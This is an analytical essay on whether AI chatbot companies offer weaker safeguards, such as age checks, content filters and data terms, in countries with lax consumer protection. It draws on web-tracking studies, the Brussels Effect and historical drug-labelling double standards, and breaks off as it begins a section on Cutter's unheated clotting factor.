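# Regulatory arbitrage in AI deployment across countries with weak consumer protection

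## What regulatory arbitrage is and how a product can differ by country

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where or how to do business to benefit from differences between countries' rules. AI chatbot companies sell in most of the world, and the rules that protect their customers vary widely by country. A company may therefore offer a safeguard in one country and withhold it in another without breaking the law in either. It is hard to establish whether AI companies do this, and why, because neglect and caution can lead to similar differences between countries.

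In *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, Murray (2026) traces the term to debates about offshore finance and complains that some writers now use it for every sort of legal avoidance. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, reviewed definitions of the term and found in all of them the idea of arranging an activity to obtain a particular legal treatment. One of Pollman's examples, from the legal scholar Victor Fleischer, is a company that would run best if it incorporated in Delaware but chooses Bermuda to save tax, which changes its legal position but not its business. Another scholar, Annelise Riles, adds the condition that in regulatory arbitrage "all relevant differences are differences of law or regulatory practice".

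Ordinary financial arbitrage tends to shrink the price difference it exploits, because traders buy where the price is low and sell where it is high. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that regulatory arbitrage has no such tendency, because the cost of complying keeps the prices apart. If this is right, a gap in consumer protection between two countries will not close merely because many companies exploit it.

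### Three ways to do it

An AI company can move its development to a lenient country by relocating engineers, training runs or its headquarters. It can sell a version of its product with fewer protections in a country whose law requires less. Or it can try a new product there first and bring it to stricter markets once its faults are known.

Relocation gets most of the political attention. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University warns that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may move to another. Companies use the same point to argue against regulation. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that regulatory arbitrage would drive AI development towards places with little oversight. The next month, it told a British consultation that companies choose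 where to train models "based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". Abiri, who opposes deregulation, doubts that rules matter this much. He cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap far more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law and restrictive immigration policy than to its digital regulation.

A law can also remove the incentive to relocate by applying wherever the product is sold. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that some commentators read the European Union's AI Act this way, so a developer could not escape it by relocating. Where the engineers work also matters much less to customers than what the product does on their phones. The subject here is therefore what companies sell and test abroad.

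Facebook is a clear example of weaker terms from before today's chatbots. Pollman recounts that the company moved responsibility for the data of 1.5 billion users from its Irish office to its US headquarters shortly before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. The website stayed the same for those users, but they came under less strict American privacy law and lost the prospect of European rights over their data.

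There is less evidence that companies try out AI products where the law is lighter. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), which examines the supervised test schemes that EU countries run for new AI systems, predicts that some developers will pick whichever national scheme looks least stringent. That is only a prediction, and it concerns schemes within one strict jurisdiction. A closer example is the January 2026 launch described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), of a feature that connects a person's medical records and wellness apps to the chatbot. OpenAI first opened it to a small group of early users to learn from them and refine it, and people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom could not join. There are several possible explanations for that choice.

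*Addressing Regulatory Arbitrage in the AI Supply Chain* (Aguilar, 2026) applies the term more widely, to the pay of Kenyan data workers and to pollution from a data centre in Memphis. These are harms to workers and neighbours, which consumer law was not meant to address.

### What consumer protection consists of

*United Nations Guidelines for Consumer Protection* (2016), published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, is the nearest thing to an agreed list of consumer protections. Under the guidelines, goods should be safe in intended and normally foreseeable use, and a manufacturer that discovers a hazard should tell the authorities without delay and, if the hazard is severe, recall the product. Sellers should describe their goods accurately, protect customers' personal data, and handle complaints quickly and cheaply. There should also be an agency with the staff and money to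 enforce the rules and obtain redress, since the other protections otherwise depend largely on the seller's goodwill.

Consumer protection can be weak on paper. UNCTAD's *Report on the implementation of the United Nations guidelines for consumer protection* (2025) counts 105 of the UN's 193 members with a dedicated consumer protection law and 99 with a main consumer authority, so at least six countries have the law without the authority. UNCTAD had no official information for another 83 members and assumed that most of them have no framework. Product safety frameworks appear to be even less common. UNCTAD's *Handbook and training on consumer product safety* reports them in 78 of the 122 countries for which it has data.

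Consumer protection can also be weak in practice. UNCTAD reports that Mozambique has a legal framework but struggles with hazardous imported vehicles because it lacks effective cooperation from foreign authorities. According to CUTS International's *CUTS Daily Bulletin # 03* (2026), the discussion at UNCTAD's expert meeting in July 2026 was similar: countries have made real progress with laws and institutions, but implementation remains the main difficulty. AI could help agencies sort complaints and spot harmful practices, but UNCTAD finds that many agencies in developing countries lack the infrastructure, expertise and money to use it. Where a government cannot monitor a market, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold expect some companies to comply and others to evade, leaving consumers unevenly protected under the same law.

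A country of any income can have weak consumer protection, which here means few binding rules on safety, marketing or data, or rules that authorities seldom enforce. The United States, for example, has no general privacy law, as Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, points out in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). Its health-privacy statute covers only data held by certain parties, such as doctors and insurers. For data held by others, Crawford says, each company sets its own rules.

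### Which parts of an AI product can vary

A chatbot consists of several parts that its maker can adjust separately.

| Part | What it does | How it can differ by country |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the answers | The newest version, an older one, or none |
| Content filters | Block dangerous or illegal requests and answers | Stricter, looser or off; well or poorly tested in the local language |
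| Age checks | Separate children from adults | A ticked box, a selfie, an identity document |
| Health and companion functions | Discuss medical matters; simulate friendship or romance | Open to all, limited or absent |
| Data terms | Set what the company may keep and use | Different rights to refuse or delete; a different responsible regulator |
| Complaint channels | Let users report harm and seek redress | A local office and language, or a web form abroad |

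Some AI products already differ by country. Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld some of their newest models in Europe, and Lancieri and colleagues report that both companies blamed unclear law. An adult whom ChatGPT has mistaken for a teenager may have to supply a live selfie or a government identity document, depending on the country. In Italy, they may have to supply both, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. At launch, ChatGPT Health could connect to medical records only in the United States.

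Companies often have a financial reason to sell the same physical product everywhere. After the EU required USB-C charging ports, Apple adopted them worldwide. Lancieri and colleagues cite this as an instance of the Brussels Effect, the tendency of companies to apply EU rules everywhere because one standard is cheaper than several. Consumers outside the EU lack that protection for much of a chatbot, because a separate age rule may need only a server setting rather than the second production line that a separate charging port requires.

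The usual tool is geoblocking, which means switching off a product or function according to the user's location. In January 2026, for example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, restricted some image functions of its chatbot Grok by location. Suppose a company called Marlow sells a companion chatbot in two countries, Norland and Sudland. Norland forbids romantic roleplay with users who have not proved they are adults. If a user's internet address is in Norland, Marlow's server keeps the romance function off until the user uploads an identity document. In Sudland, a fourteen-year-old can turn the function on by ticking a box marked "over 18", even though the model is the same and Marlow has already built the identity check. A teenager in Norland can get around the block with a VPN, which makes an internet address appear to be somewhere else.

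### Four explanations for a difference

Marlow's conduct is a double standard because the company gives customers in different countries different levels of protection. The term describes what an outsider can observe and doesn't imply a cause.

The cause may be arbitrage, in which case the company has the safeguard and could extend it cheaply, but withholds it where the law doesn't require it because doing so is more profitable. The difference should then follow the law and little else, so Riles's condition can serve as a test. The best comparison is between countries with the same language and similar incomes but different rules, or within one country before and after its law changes. If Sudland copies Norland's statute and Marlow's identity check appears there within a week, engineering was not the obstacle. Internal documents could show the motive directly, though outsiders seldom see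 them.

Under-investment is probably another common reason for poorer protection. The company decided that the market or the language was not worth the expense, and may not even have looked up the local law. For example, a filter trained mostly on English may miss a request for a poison recipe in a low-resource language, which has little text available for training and testing AI models. Gaps of this kind should follow language and revenue. Maltese would make a good test, since Malta is bound by EU law but has only about half a million people. If a chatbot's filters fail as often in Maltese as in equally small languages outside the EU, lax law is a poor explanation for the failures. Under-investment and arbitrage can overlap, though, because the risk of a large fine can make protection in a small market worth the expense.

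Caution under strict law works in the opposite direction, so that customers in the strict country get the product late or never. Press accounts explained Europe's exclusion from ChatGPT Health in this way. Axios mentioned additional compliance measures, and heise online's *ChatGPT Health* pointed to the GDPR's tight conditions on health data and the chance that the function would count as a medical device. OpenAI's announcement gave no reason for leaving Europe out, but it did say that the early users would help the company learn, so the launch also fits the idea of trying a product out where the law is lighter. If Europeans eventually receive protections that the early users never had, that would suggest that those users ran a risk on everyone else's behalf. If they receive an identical product after a delay for legal review, that would point to caution. Caution can delay even a safeguard.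 OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* put the EU launch of its system for estimating whether a user is under 18 some weeks behind the initial launch "to account for regional requirements".

Finally, a difference may be legitimate local adaptation, such as a local crisis line number, advice on a disease common in the region, or a different list of accepted identity documents. Persona, which checks ages for OpenAI, accepts different documents in different countries, and this alone makes nobody less safe. But a company can also describe a cut in protection as an adaptation, and medicine labels that carry fewer warnings in some countries than in others raise the same suspicion. It helps to ask whether local doctors or regulators wanted the change, and whether the company's adaptations are ever stricter than the version sold at home. If every adaptation removes a warning, local need probably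 isn't the reason.

### Soft law and binding law

Whether a double standard breaks a rule depends on the kind of rule. A regulator or a court can enforce binding law. For example, European authorities can fine a company under the GDPR. Soft law consists of codes, principles and recommendations that no court enforces unless a country writes them into its own law. A safety commitment is a company's public promise about testing, safeguards or limits on its products. It is not law, but an agency with powers over misleading marketing may sometimes be able to hold the company to it.

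*Consumer product safety* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2025 by 179 votes to 3, approves a set of principles, one of which asks businesses to provide equivalent levels of safety in every country where they operate. This goes further than the older UNCTAD guidelines, which expect a company to obey the law of each country where it does business, along with any international standards that country has accepted. Under those guidelines a lower standard abroad can be acceptable, though governments should try to raise it. The new principles are soft law, however. The Assembly only "recommends" that governments implement them, and the text mentions neither software nor AI.

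A government could instead adopt a home-country rule, which applies its own law to what companies export from its territory. The UN General Assembly recalled an earlier UN recommendation that partly resembles such a rule. It encourages states to stop products they know to be unsafe at home from crossing borders, but it is also soft law. The working group whose efforts preceded the 2025 principles had excluded food, drugs and medical devices, reasoning that separate regulations often cover them.

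Infant formula and medicines are nevertheless the usual comparison for AI, because multinational companies sold both under strict rules in some countries and loose ones in others, to people who could not easily judge the products themselves. Researchers also have decades of labels and health records to study. The controversy over formula led to the 1981 International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes (the Code), which covers formula and other products marketed as replacing breast milk. The Code provides a long record of how companies behave under soft law.

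## When companies gain from lower standards abroad

A company that sells under both strict and lenient laws can make one version that satisfies the strict law and sell it everywhere. Or it can keep a second, less protected version for the lenient markets. The second version pays when

n × (s − e) > F

where n is the number of users in the lenient market, s is what the company saves per user each year by omitting a safeguard, e is the expected legal and reputational cost per user of omitting it, and F is the yearly cost of keeping two versions.

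Suppose Marlow, the invented companion-chatbot company, has 100 million users in Sudland. Its identity check costs $0.50 per user a year, including fees and the loss of customers who give up at the upload screen. Maintaining a separate version without the check costs $5 million a year. If the expected cost of omitting the check, e, is $0.10 per user, Marlow saves 100 million × $0.40, or $40 million, so it releases the separate version. If lawsuits become likelier and e rises to $0.48, the saving falls to $2 million and Marlow keeps the check. The break-even point is $0.45. Sudland could therefore protect its teenagers without copying Norland's statute if something else raised e above $0.45. A statute that nobody enforces would barely change e.

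Small markets can also be at risk, because Marlow can run the same unprotected version everywhere outside Norland. It then pays F once, and n becomes the total number of users in all those countries. If Marlow made a version for only one country, with five million users and e at $0.10, it would gain only $2 million by splitting.

The inequality leaves out any concern a company has for its users' safety, which is unfair to some companies, and even a company's own lawyers can only guess at e. The inequality can still help identify which safeguards a company would be tempted to drop.

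### Why software is cheap to split

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, written before the EU adopted its AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) argue that the cost of keeping two versions of a product depends on how early in development they must diverge. If a law requires different training data, the company may have to train and maintain a second model. If the law only requires a notice that the user is talking to a machine, the company can change the interface. Tesla made a late change of this kind when it used a software update to reduce Autopilot functions only in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung also expect that companies can identify European customers cheaply, since an internet address or a national app store is usually enough.

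F should therefore be small for age checks, separate content filters and data terms, and large for anything a company trains into the model itself. If so, safeguards trained into the model are more likely to reach users in countries with weak consumer protection, though they may work less well in some languages.

But a small F alone does not make splitting worthwhile. Once a company has built a safeguard for a strict market, it has already spent the development money, and using the safeguard elsewhere may take only a little computing, which would put s near zero. If s is below e, the company loses by omitting the safeguard even when a second version is free.

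Some safeguards keep costing money after they are built. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, and they expect such numbers to grow almost in proportion to users unless machines take over the work. Other safeguards reduce revenue because they limit advertising or drive customers away. Arbitrage is most plausible for these two kinds of safeguard. When a company withholds a safeguard that is already built and costs almost nothing to run, an oversight or indifference is at least as likely an explanation.

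Some safeguards need new work in each language. Suppose a filter for a language with two million users costs $1 million a year to build, test and maintain, and going without it has an expected cost of $0.10 per user. The company would be spending $1 million to avoid $200,000, so it doesn't build the filter, even if nobody there has thought about lax law. If a regulator raised the expected cost to $1 per user, the filter would avoid $2 million and be worth building. Stricter law could therefore fix this under-investment, even though the company didn't enter the market because its law was lax.

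### When strict rules spread

Anu Bradford's theory of the Brussels Effect explains when a company will choose a single version that meets European rules. The EU market must be too large to abandon, and the EU must be able to regulate and willing to do so more strictly than others. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* explains that Bradford also requires "inelasticity", meaning producers cannot easily divert their business away from the regulated market, and "non-divisibility", meaning they cannot cheaply supply that market separately. Non-divisibility amounts to a large F, and many chatbot safeguards don't meet that condition.

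A company may apply a stricter rule abroad even when following the lower local standard would save it money. Siegmann and Anderljung note that Google and Facebook applied an EU code on illegal hate speech worldwide, even though moderation is expensive. They suggest that in a market with few competitors, all the companies can adopt the costlier standard together, so none is at a disadvantage.

Web privacy is a better test than single examples because researchers can load the same website from many countries and compare what it does. In 2018 Google and Facebook announced that their GDPR changes would apply worldwide, which many commentators took as proof of the Brussels Effect. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter (2022) tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites weekly from November 2017 to October 2019 to see whether other companies had done the same. Many American services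 rewrote their policies, but only a small minority gave Americans the full European terms. Most protected Europeans better than Americans.

Later studies measured what websites did rather than what their privacy policies promised. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, loaded 525 globally popular websites from each of ten countries and counted connections to companies that track users. The sites made 50.5% fewer such connections when the visitor was in the EU. Only 28% showed a cookie banner in all ten countries. Yu and colleagues count this as a moderate Brussels Effect, but conclude that EU law acts mainly as a "Brussels shield", which protects Europeans and leaves others as they were.

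Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap in *RegTrack* before visitors had clicked on anything. Websites contacted an average of 9.3 advertising and tracking domains when loaded from France and 48.5 when loaded from Ohio. The visitor's location mattered more than where the site was hosted. Once visitors accepted all cookies, the averages rose to 33.9 in France and 56.2 in Ohio, which removed much of the gap. Prasad and colleagues cite research in which 72% of people accepted.

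An older study, *The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices* (van Eijk, Asghari and colleagues, 2021), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It loaded 1,500 European, American and Canadian websites from 18 countries and found that the ending of the web address predicted whether a cookie notice appeared, while the user's location did not, except on .com sites. That exception may explain much of the disagreement. A site with a national ending has most of its audience at home and little reason to maintain two versions, but a global .com site, like an AI chatbot, has more to gain from doing so.

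These websites had already built a less intrusive version for Europe, so engineering cannot have been the main obstacle to offering it elsewhere. Tracking earns advertising money, which gives the websites a large gain from lower standards abroad. This is the closest parallel outside AI, and it suggests that AI companies would behave similarly where a safeguard costs them revenue.

The tracking figures also suggest that enforcement matters more than the wording of a law. Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa all require consent before tracking, but Yu and colleagues rate their enforcement as low. According to Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*, tracking in these countries is much closer to the level in places that allow it until the user objects than to the level in Germany and Spain. However, Germany and Spain were the only countries whose enforcement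 was rated high, and both belong to a very large single market, so either enforcement or market size could explain the difference.

The newest evidence of a Brussels Effect in AI is thin. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Only 13% had a formal framework for governing their use of AI. Of those, 53% cited the EU's AI Act, and 47% of the companies citing it had headquarters outside the EU. These roughly 96 companies are about 3% of the sample. Some of them presumably sell in Europe and must obey the Act there anyway, and citing the Act does not show that a company follows it for customers outside Europe.

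The Act's penalties are also untested. New transparency duties for chatbots took effect on 2 August 2026, but Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported later that month that the EU's AI Office had not yet pursued any company for misconduct. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) argues that postponing key parts of the Act would further weaken Europe's influence over global rules. Siegmann and Anderljung still had good reasons to expect some spread beyond Europe, particularly for medical devices and requirements that reach deep into a system's design, but a Brussels shield looks more likely for the outer layers of a chatbot.

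### The race to the bottom

Governments also respond to differences in law. In a race to the bottom, one government loosens its rules to attract investment, its neighbours loosen theirs to keep up, and the first government loses its advantage. They all end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen alone and no extra investment.

Governments compete by lowering standards only if businesses can move and the rules cost enough to influence where they go. Governments must also value the investment more than the protection they give up, and have no agreement that stops them from undercutting one another. Frankenreiter notes that Congress cited fear of such competition between American states as a reason for passing federal environmental laws. Scholars of American corporate law have argued for decades over whether competition between states erodes shareholder protection or produces more efficient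 law.

Consumer protection fits the argument imperfectly, because the rules that apply usually depend on where the customer is. Marlow can sell in Sudland without moving anyone there, so Sudland gains no jobs by abolishing its age rule. Its government may still fear that Marlow will launch there late or not at all, and how serious that would be depends on the benefits of early access. Rules on training data or data centres fit the argument better, because they affect where a company puts its engineers and buildings.

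The first step of the argument is that companies move to lenient countries, which economists have tested mostly by studying pollution. The "pollution haven hypothesis" holds that companies shift investment to countries with laxer environmental rules. Early studies found so little support that Javorcik and Wei called it a "popular myth" in 2003. Researchers attributed the weak results to the fact that complying with pollution rules often costs little compared with relocating. However, Rema Hanna's 2010 study of tighter American air-pollution law found that American multinationals responded by expanding abroad, where their assets in polluting industries grew by 5.3% and their output by 9%. But the more heavily regulated companies did not favour developing countries over others.

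Chiappini and Gerard (2025), in *Environmental regulation and foreign direct investments*, report a much larger association. They scored countries on climate laws, environmental treaties and how far emissions fell below the level predicted from their industries. They compared these scores with investment from 111 countries into 121 countries between 2001 and 2018. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 22.3% less foreign investment, and the association was stronger in emerging economies.

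Chiappini and Gerard's 22.3% figure is based on total foreign investment, including banking and insurance, so it does not measure the movement of polluting factories alone. They also acknowledge that companies may respond to expected changes across a whole region, in which case the result would be a correlation, not an effect of one country's law.

One study found no significant association between stricter rules and investment among the two-fifths of countries with the laxest rules. If that holds for other kinds of regulation, a country with very weak rules could strengthen them somewhat without driving investors away, and would gain little by weakening them further.

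Chiappini and Gerard also found that investors responded to domestic laws on paper and not to measured enforcement, which seems to contradict the tracking results. But they measured enforcement using emissions rather than inspections or fines, so they may have missed what companies notice. Factories also last for decades, so their owners must consider what today's statute implies about future costs, while a website's operator can wait until a regulator starts issuing fines and change the settings that week. Chatbots are more like websites in this way, so the tracking results are probably the better guide.

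Even when companies do move, the receiving country is not always worse off. Demena's meta-analysis, *The effect of FDI on environmental emissions*, combined 1,006 estimates from 65 studies and found that foreign investment had almost no effect on emissions, and that it reduced them after allowing for differences between the studies. A foreign factory that left a strict country may still be cleaner than its local competitors. Similarly, a chatbot with weaker safeguards than its European version may be safer than what people would otherwise use, though that would not excuse withholding a safeguard that costs almost nothing.

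### Arbitrage against fragmentation

Lancieri and colleagues treat AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government can extend its enforcement, perhaps beyond its borders, or tolerate the evasion. A company that finds the rules too costly can leave.

In the journal article *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri and colleagues argue that governments and companies must trade off the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation. If countries keep different rules and tolerate some evasion, companies can exploit the gaps. If every country insists on its own rules, companies must build many versions and lose the savings of scale, and some markets get no product at all. Countries could avoid both risks by agreeing on common rules, but Lancieri and colleagues expect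 this mostly within groups of countries with similar interests.

They consider a Brussels Effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments now tie AI rules to industrial policy and national security. They expect countries to insist on their own rules on matters such as training data and computing infrastructure, and to cooperate where they benefit. They worry most that companies might persuade governments everywhere to adopt weak rules. Arbitrage would then be unnecessary, because companies would not have to relocate to avoid strong protections.

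Most of the examples come from the United States, the EU and China, whose markets companies are reluctant to lose. A small, poor country has less leverage because a company can credibly threaten to stay away. Such a country would probably gain most from joining a club of countries with shared rules, but may also have the least influence over those rules.

### The objection to exported European rules

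Bhatti (2026), in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, disputes that the spread of European rules benefits people in countries with weak protection, and calls it "regulatory imperialism". Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Bhatti argues that poorer countries copy these rules to keep access to European markets, although they had no part in writing them and often lack the staff to administer them. Local companies then spend scarce money on compliance, while large Western competitors absorb the cost easily.

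Bhatti argues persuasively that some countries have received little in return. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate. Bhatti counted 16 such decisions in January 2026, and only two, for Argentina and Uruguay, covered countries in the Global South. Kenya had modelled its 2019 data law on the GDPR with EU support and still had no decision. Bhatti also cites research that found up to 14% more digital trade in countries that obtained one, so part of the complaint is that the EU withholds this benefit, not that the rules are worthless.

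The evidence of economic damage is weaker. Bhatti cites estimates that restrictions on data flows reduced South Africa's output by 9.1% and Indonesia's by 7.8% between 2013 and 2018. The GDPR only took effect in 2018, so laws copied from it can have caused little of that loss.

The objection also applies mainly to governments that copy European statutes. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes such copying, as in Chile, from companies' voluntary use of European rules abroad. Bradford argues that market forces are often enough to bring about this voluntary use, without EU coercion. If Marlow switches on its existing identity check in Sudland, no ministry or new agency has to administer it, and local start-ups face no new paperwork.

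Voluntary extension can still hurt people, as Frankenreiter points out. A company that applies a strict rule everywhere only because two versions cost too much may do so even where it and its customers would both prefer the local standard. Marlow's age check, for example, would shut out any adult in Sudland who has no identity document. If a company had extended the check because its customers wanted it, it would have a reason to find another way for those adults to prove their age.

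## Medicines and baby foods compared country by country

Printing an existing warning on a medicine label costs almost nothing, so a company gains little by dropping it abroad unless the warning discourages doctors from prescribing the medicine. Since the 1970s, researchers have checked whether companies drop warnings by comparing what the same company sells and tells customers in different countries.

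### Drug information in the United States and Latin America

Milton Silverman, a researcher at the University of California, made an influential early comparison of prescribing information in the United States and Latin America in *The Drugging of the Americas* (1976). He chose 26 medicines with established benefits and known hazards that the same company or its affiliates sold in both regions. For the United States he used the Physicians' Desk Reference, which reprints labels approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For Latin America he used the commercial prescribing guides that doctors consult there. Drug companies supply the text for these guides, but the publishers edit it.

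One of the medicines was chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that in rare cases causes aplastic anaemia, a blood disease that kills at least 40% of those who develop it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Drug Labeling in Developing Countries* (1993), a report to the US Congress, summarises Silverman's findings. The American entry restricted the drug to typhoid fever and a few other serious illnesses. Latin American guides also recommended it for tonsillitis and whooping cough, and the entries for Central America, Argentina and Ecuador contained no warnings.

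Silverman also examined 20 Latin American entries for contraceptive pills. Fourteen contained warnings against prescribing them to women with thrombophlebitis (vein inflammation with blood clots). Only four had the same warning for unexplained vaginal bleeding, and eleven listed no side effects. Unlike the American entries, the guides also recommended the pills for premenstrual tension and various menstrual disorders.

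The companies knew about these hazards, because they had already described them to American doctors. The comparison establishes a double standard, but not the motive for it. Some companies blamed the publishers of the guides for cutting their text. A former president of the American drug manufacturers' association blamed foreign law, which he said "may forbid the sorts of disclosure required by the FDA". Critics replied that companies selling the same drug in the same country gave different warnings, and that governments did not regulate most of the guides. That is a good answer to the legal excuse, but it doesn't address the claim that publishers cut the text.

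A small Nigerian study from the early 1980s avoids both problems. The pharmacologist Nosakhare Guy Osifo read the leaflets inside packs of medicine from American companies, which no guide publisher had edited. American law required most finished medicines exported from the United States to carry the American label, but it did not cover medicines that foreign subsidiaries made or packed. The four leaflets from direct exports were identical or very close to the American text. Leaflets in 18 products from foreign subsidiaries listed more uses and fewer warnings.

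Nigerian law applied to both groups, so it cannot explain the difference. But four leaflets is a very small sample, and the direct exports may have been a different kind of medicine. Osifo found, for example, that drugs for critically ill patients came with fuller leaflets. Still, no other medicine study here comes as close to isolating the effect of a law, and the result suggests that companies supplied the full warnings when their home country required them.

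### Other regions, and what changed after publicity

Silverman, Philip Lee and Mia Lydecker extended the work to Africa and Southeast Asia in *Prescriptions for Death* (1982), which covered 515 guide entries for 34 medicines. The antibiotic tetracycline can discolour children's teeth and interfere with bone growth, so doctors usually avoid it late in pregnancy. Only nine of 90 tetracycline products in developing countries had a warning about pregnancy, and 35 had no specific warnings.

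*How the Drug Companies Kill One Million People a Year* (Multinational Monitor, 1982), an extract from the book, adds that a manufacturer might warn doctors about a product in one poor country but not in another. This could reflect different local rules or local managers whom headquarters barely supervised, and does not look like a single policy for poor countries. Domestic companies also left out warnings, so multinationals were not lowering an otherwise high local standard.

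The magazine's headline makes a stronger claim than the book, in which Silverman and colleagues wrote that drugs "may be responsible" for at least a million deaths a year in developing countries. Some of those deaths would have occurred no matter how good the labels were, and comparing printed entries cannot show how many a warning would have prevented.

A further survey by Silverman and colleagues, published in 1984, found a "marked improvement". Suitable warnings appeared for 109 of 117 tetracycline products. For products containing the painkiller dipyrone, the share with a warning about a potentially fatal blood disorder had risen from half to about three-quarters. The samples differed from those in the earlier book, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. An international industry federation said companies had responded to *The Drugging of the Americas* with internal policies to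 make their claims consistent worldwide. If so, publicity led companies to add warnings that local law had not got them to include, by making it riskier to leave them out. The improvement also makes it unlikely that local law had forbidden many of these warnings.

### A survey of ordinary labels

Silverman chose drugs with known hazards, which made omissions easier to find but made the sample a poor guide to how common they were. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore sampled the full product lists of the major US-based drug companies in Brazil, Kenya, Panama and Thailand, taking a fifth to a quarter of each company's products, whether or not they were dangerous. It fully evaluated 241 labels from about 1988 to 1990. For each product, it used the most complete document that local doctors could easily get, usually the leaflet in the pack.

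Staff first compared each label with the American one, or with a standard reference work if no American label was available. They found thousands of differences, many of them trivial. A group of doctors and pharmacologists then kept only those that could prevent a doctor from using the drug safely and effectively. Companies had two chances to answer each criticism, and the Office dropped those they answered adequately.

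The evaluators scored eight sections of each label from 0 to 2. They gave a section a 2 if a doctor relying on it was substantially likely to use the drug in a way that could kill or severely injure some patients, or do lesser but real harm to many. The section scores determined an overall score from 0 to 3.

| Overall score | Meaning | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No medically important problem | 78 (32%) |
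| 1 | Lesser problems only | 40 (17%) |
| 2 | One section with a serious problem | 64 (27%) |
| 3 | Two or more sections with serious problems | 59 (24%) |

About half the labels had at least one serious problem. Warnings and precautions were the worst section, with serious problems in 79 labels. *Statement of Sidney M. Wolfe, M.D.* (1993), by a consumer advocate who served on the expert group, names some of the worst products. One was Pfizer's Feldene, which the FDA had approved for two forms of arthritis. The foreign label recommended it for almost any condition needing pain relief or reduced inflammation, and did not mention that doses above 20 milligrams greatly increase the risk of ulcers.

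Several companies objected that the Office had treated American labels as the world standard. One company checked each criticism against labels in 21 industrialised countries and rejected the criticism if even one of them matched its own label on that point. Its scores improved considerably, but the test was lenient because a label could pass by sharing one omission with an Italian label and another with a Japanese one. The comparison does show that labels also vary among rich countries, so some of the gap may reflect unusually strict American labelling.

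The Office ran a fairer check against model prescribing information from the World Health Organization (WHO), which was available for 23 of the drugs. The WHO text fully supported 40 of the 52 relevant criticisms, partly supported five, and agreed with the company's label on the other seven. Most of the serious problems were therefore probably real.

Silverman and colleagues examined labels from the same years and judged multinationals more favourably, finding most of them willing to disclose major hazards. Ten drug companies partly funded the study, but its method may also explain the difference. The study checked particular uses and warnings for each drug, while the Office examined whole labels. It could therefore miss omissions when a company disclosed the one hazard that critics had publicised but left out several others.

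Wolfe said there was little question that the labels had caused "many thousands of preventable deaths and injuries", but the survey did not count deaths or injuries. It rated the danger to patients if doctors relied on the label, and some doctors would have known the risks from their training or other reference books. Wolfe may be right that the number was large, but estimating it would require records of what doctors prescribed and what happened to their patients.

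### Clioquinol

Warnings matter less when a company should not be selling the medicine at all. The Swiss company Ciba, later Ciba-Geigy, sold clioquinol as a remedy for travellers' diarrhoea. In the 1960s a Swiss vet told the company that several dogs had died of epileptic fits after taking it. New Internationalist (1981) reports that Ciba warned vets two years later and that staff in its own laboratories had similar worries.

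By then, people in Japan were developing subacute myelo-optic neuropathy (SMON), a nerve disease that can cause paralysis and blindness. Researchers eventually traced it to clioquinol. Japanese victims filed over 5,000 lawsuits against the company, which had paid them more than $490 million by 1981, according to Multinational Monitor (1993). *Change in Activities of Daily Living, Functional Capacity, and Life Satisfaction*, a study of Japanese patients followed until 2007, reported that over 2,000 people were still living with the disease.

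Japan and the United States had banned clioquinol by the mid-1970s, but many other countries still allowed it, often without a prescription. In 1974 and 1975 the International Organization of Consumers Unions collected 107 products containing the drug from 39 countries. Of the 83 that came with leaflets, only 45 mentioned nerve damage, and 34 told patients to stop taking the drug at the first sign of it. Fifty recommended the drug for preventing diarrhoea, which meant giving it to healthy people.

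The scientific argument for treating Japan differently was that patients there had taken large doses for long periods. Lareb (2016), the Dutch centre for monitoring drug side effects, states that nerve symptoms appeared only after a total of 10 to 50 grams. Doctors had not seen them after a ten-day course of 750 milligrams a day, or 7.5 grams in total. A company could therefore have believed that short courses were safe.

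But a company that believed this should have set clear limits on the dose. Twenty leaflets gave no recommended dose. Others allowed up to 1,500 milligrams a day or courses of up to 28 days, and a patient who followed both maximums would have taken 42 grams. Leaflets from two rich countries, Britain and New Zealand, also lacked important warnings, although they did tell users to stop after three days.

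Ciba-Geigy withdrew all its oral clioquinol products worldwide in 1985, about a decade after the consumer survey. Until then, the drug's availability had depended largely on which governments had banned it, which is consistent with arbitrage. The dispute over doses could partly explain, other than by arbitrage, why the company kept selling the drug, but it doesn't explain why leaflets allowed dangerous doses.

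### Unheated clotting factor

Internal documents provide much better evidence of motive for Cutter Biological, a unit of the German company Bayer. Cutter made Factor VIII concentrate, which lets the blood of people with haemophilia clot. Each batch combined plasma from 10,000 or more donors, so a few donors with HIV could contaminate all of it, and no test in the early 1980s could identify them. Heating the concentrate killed the virus.

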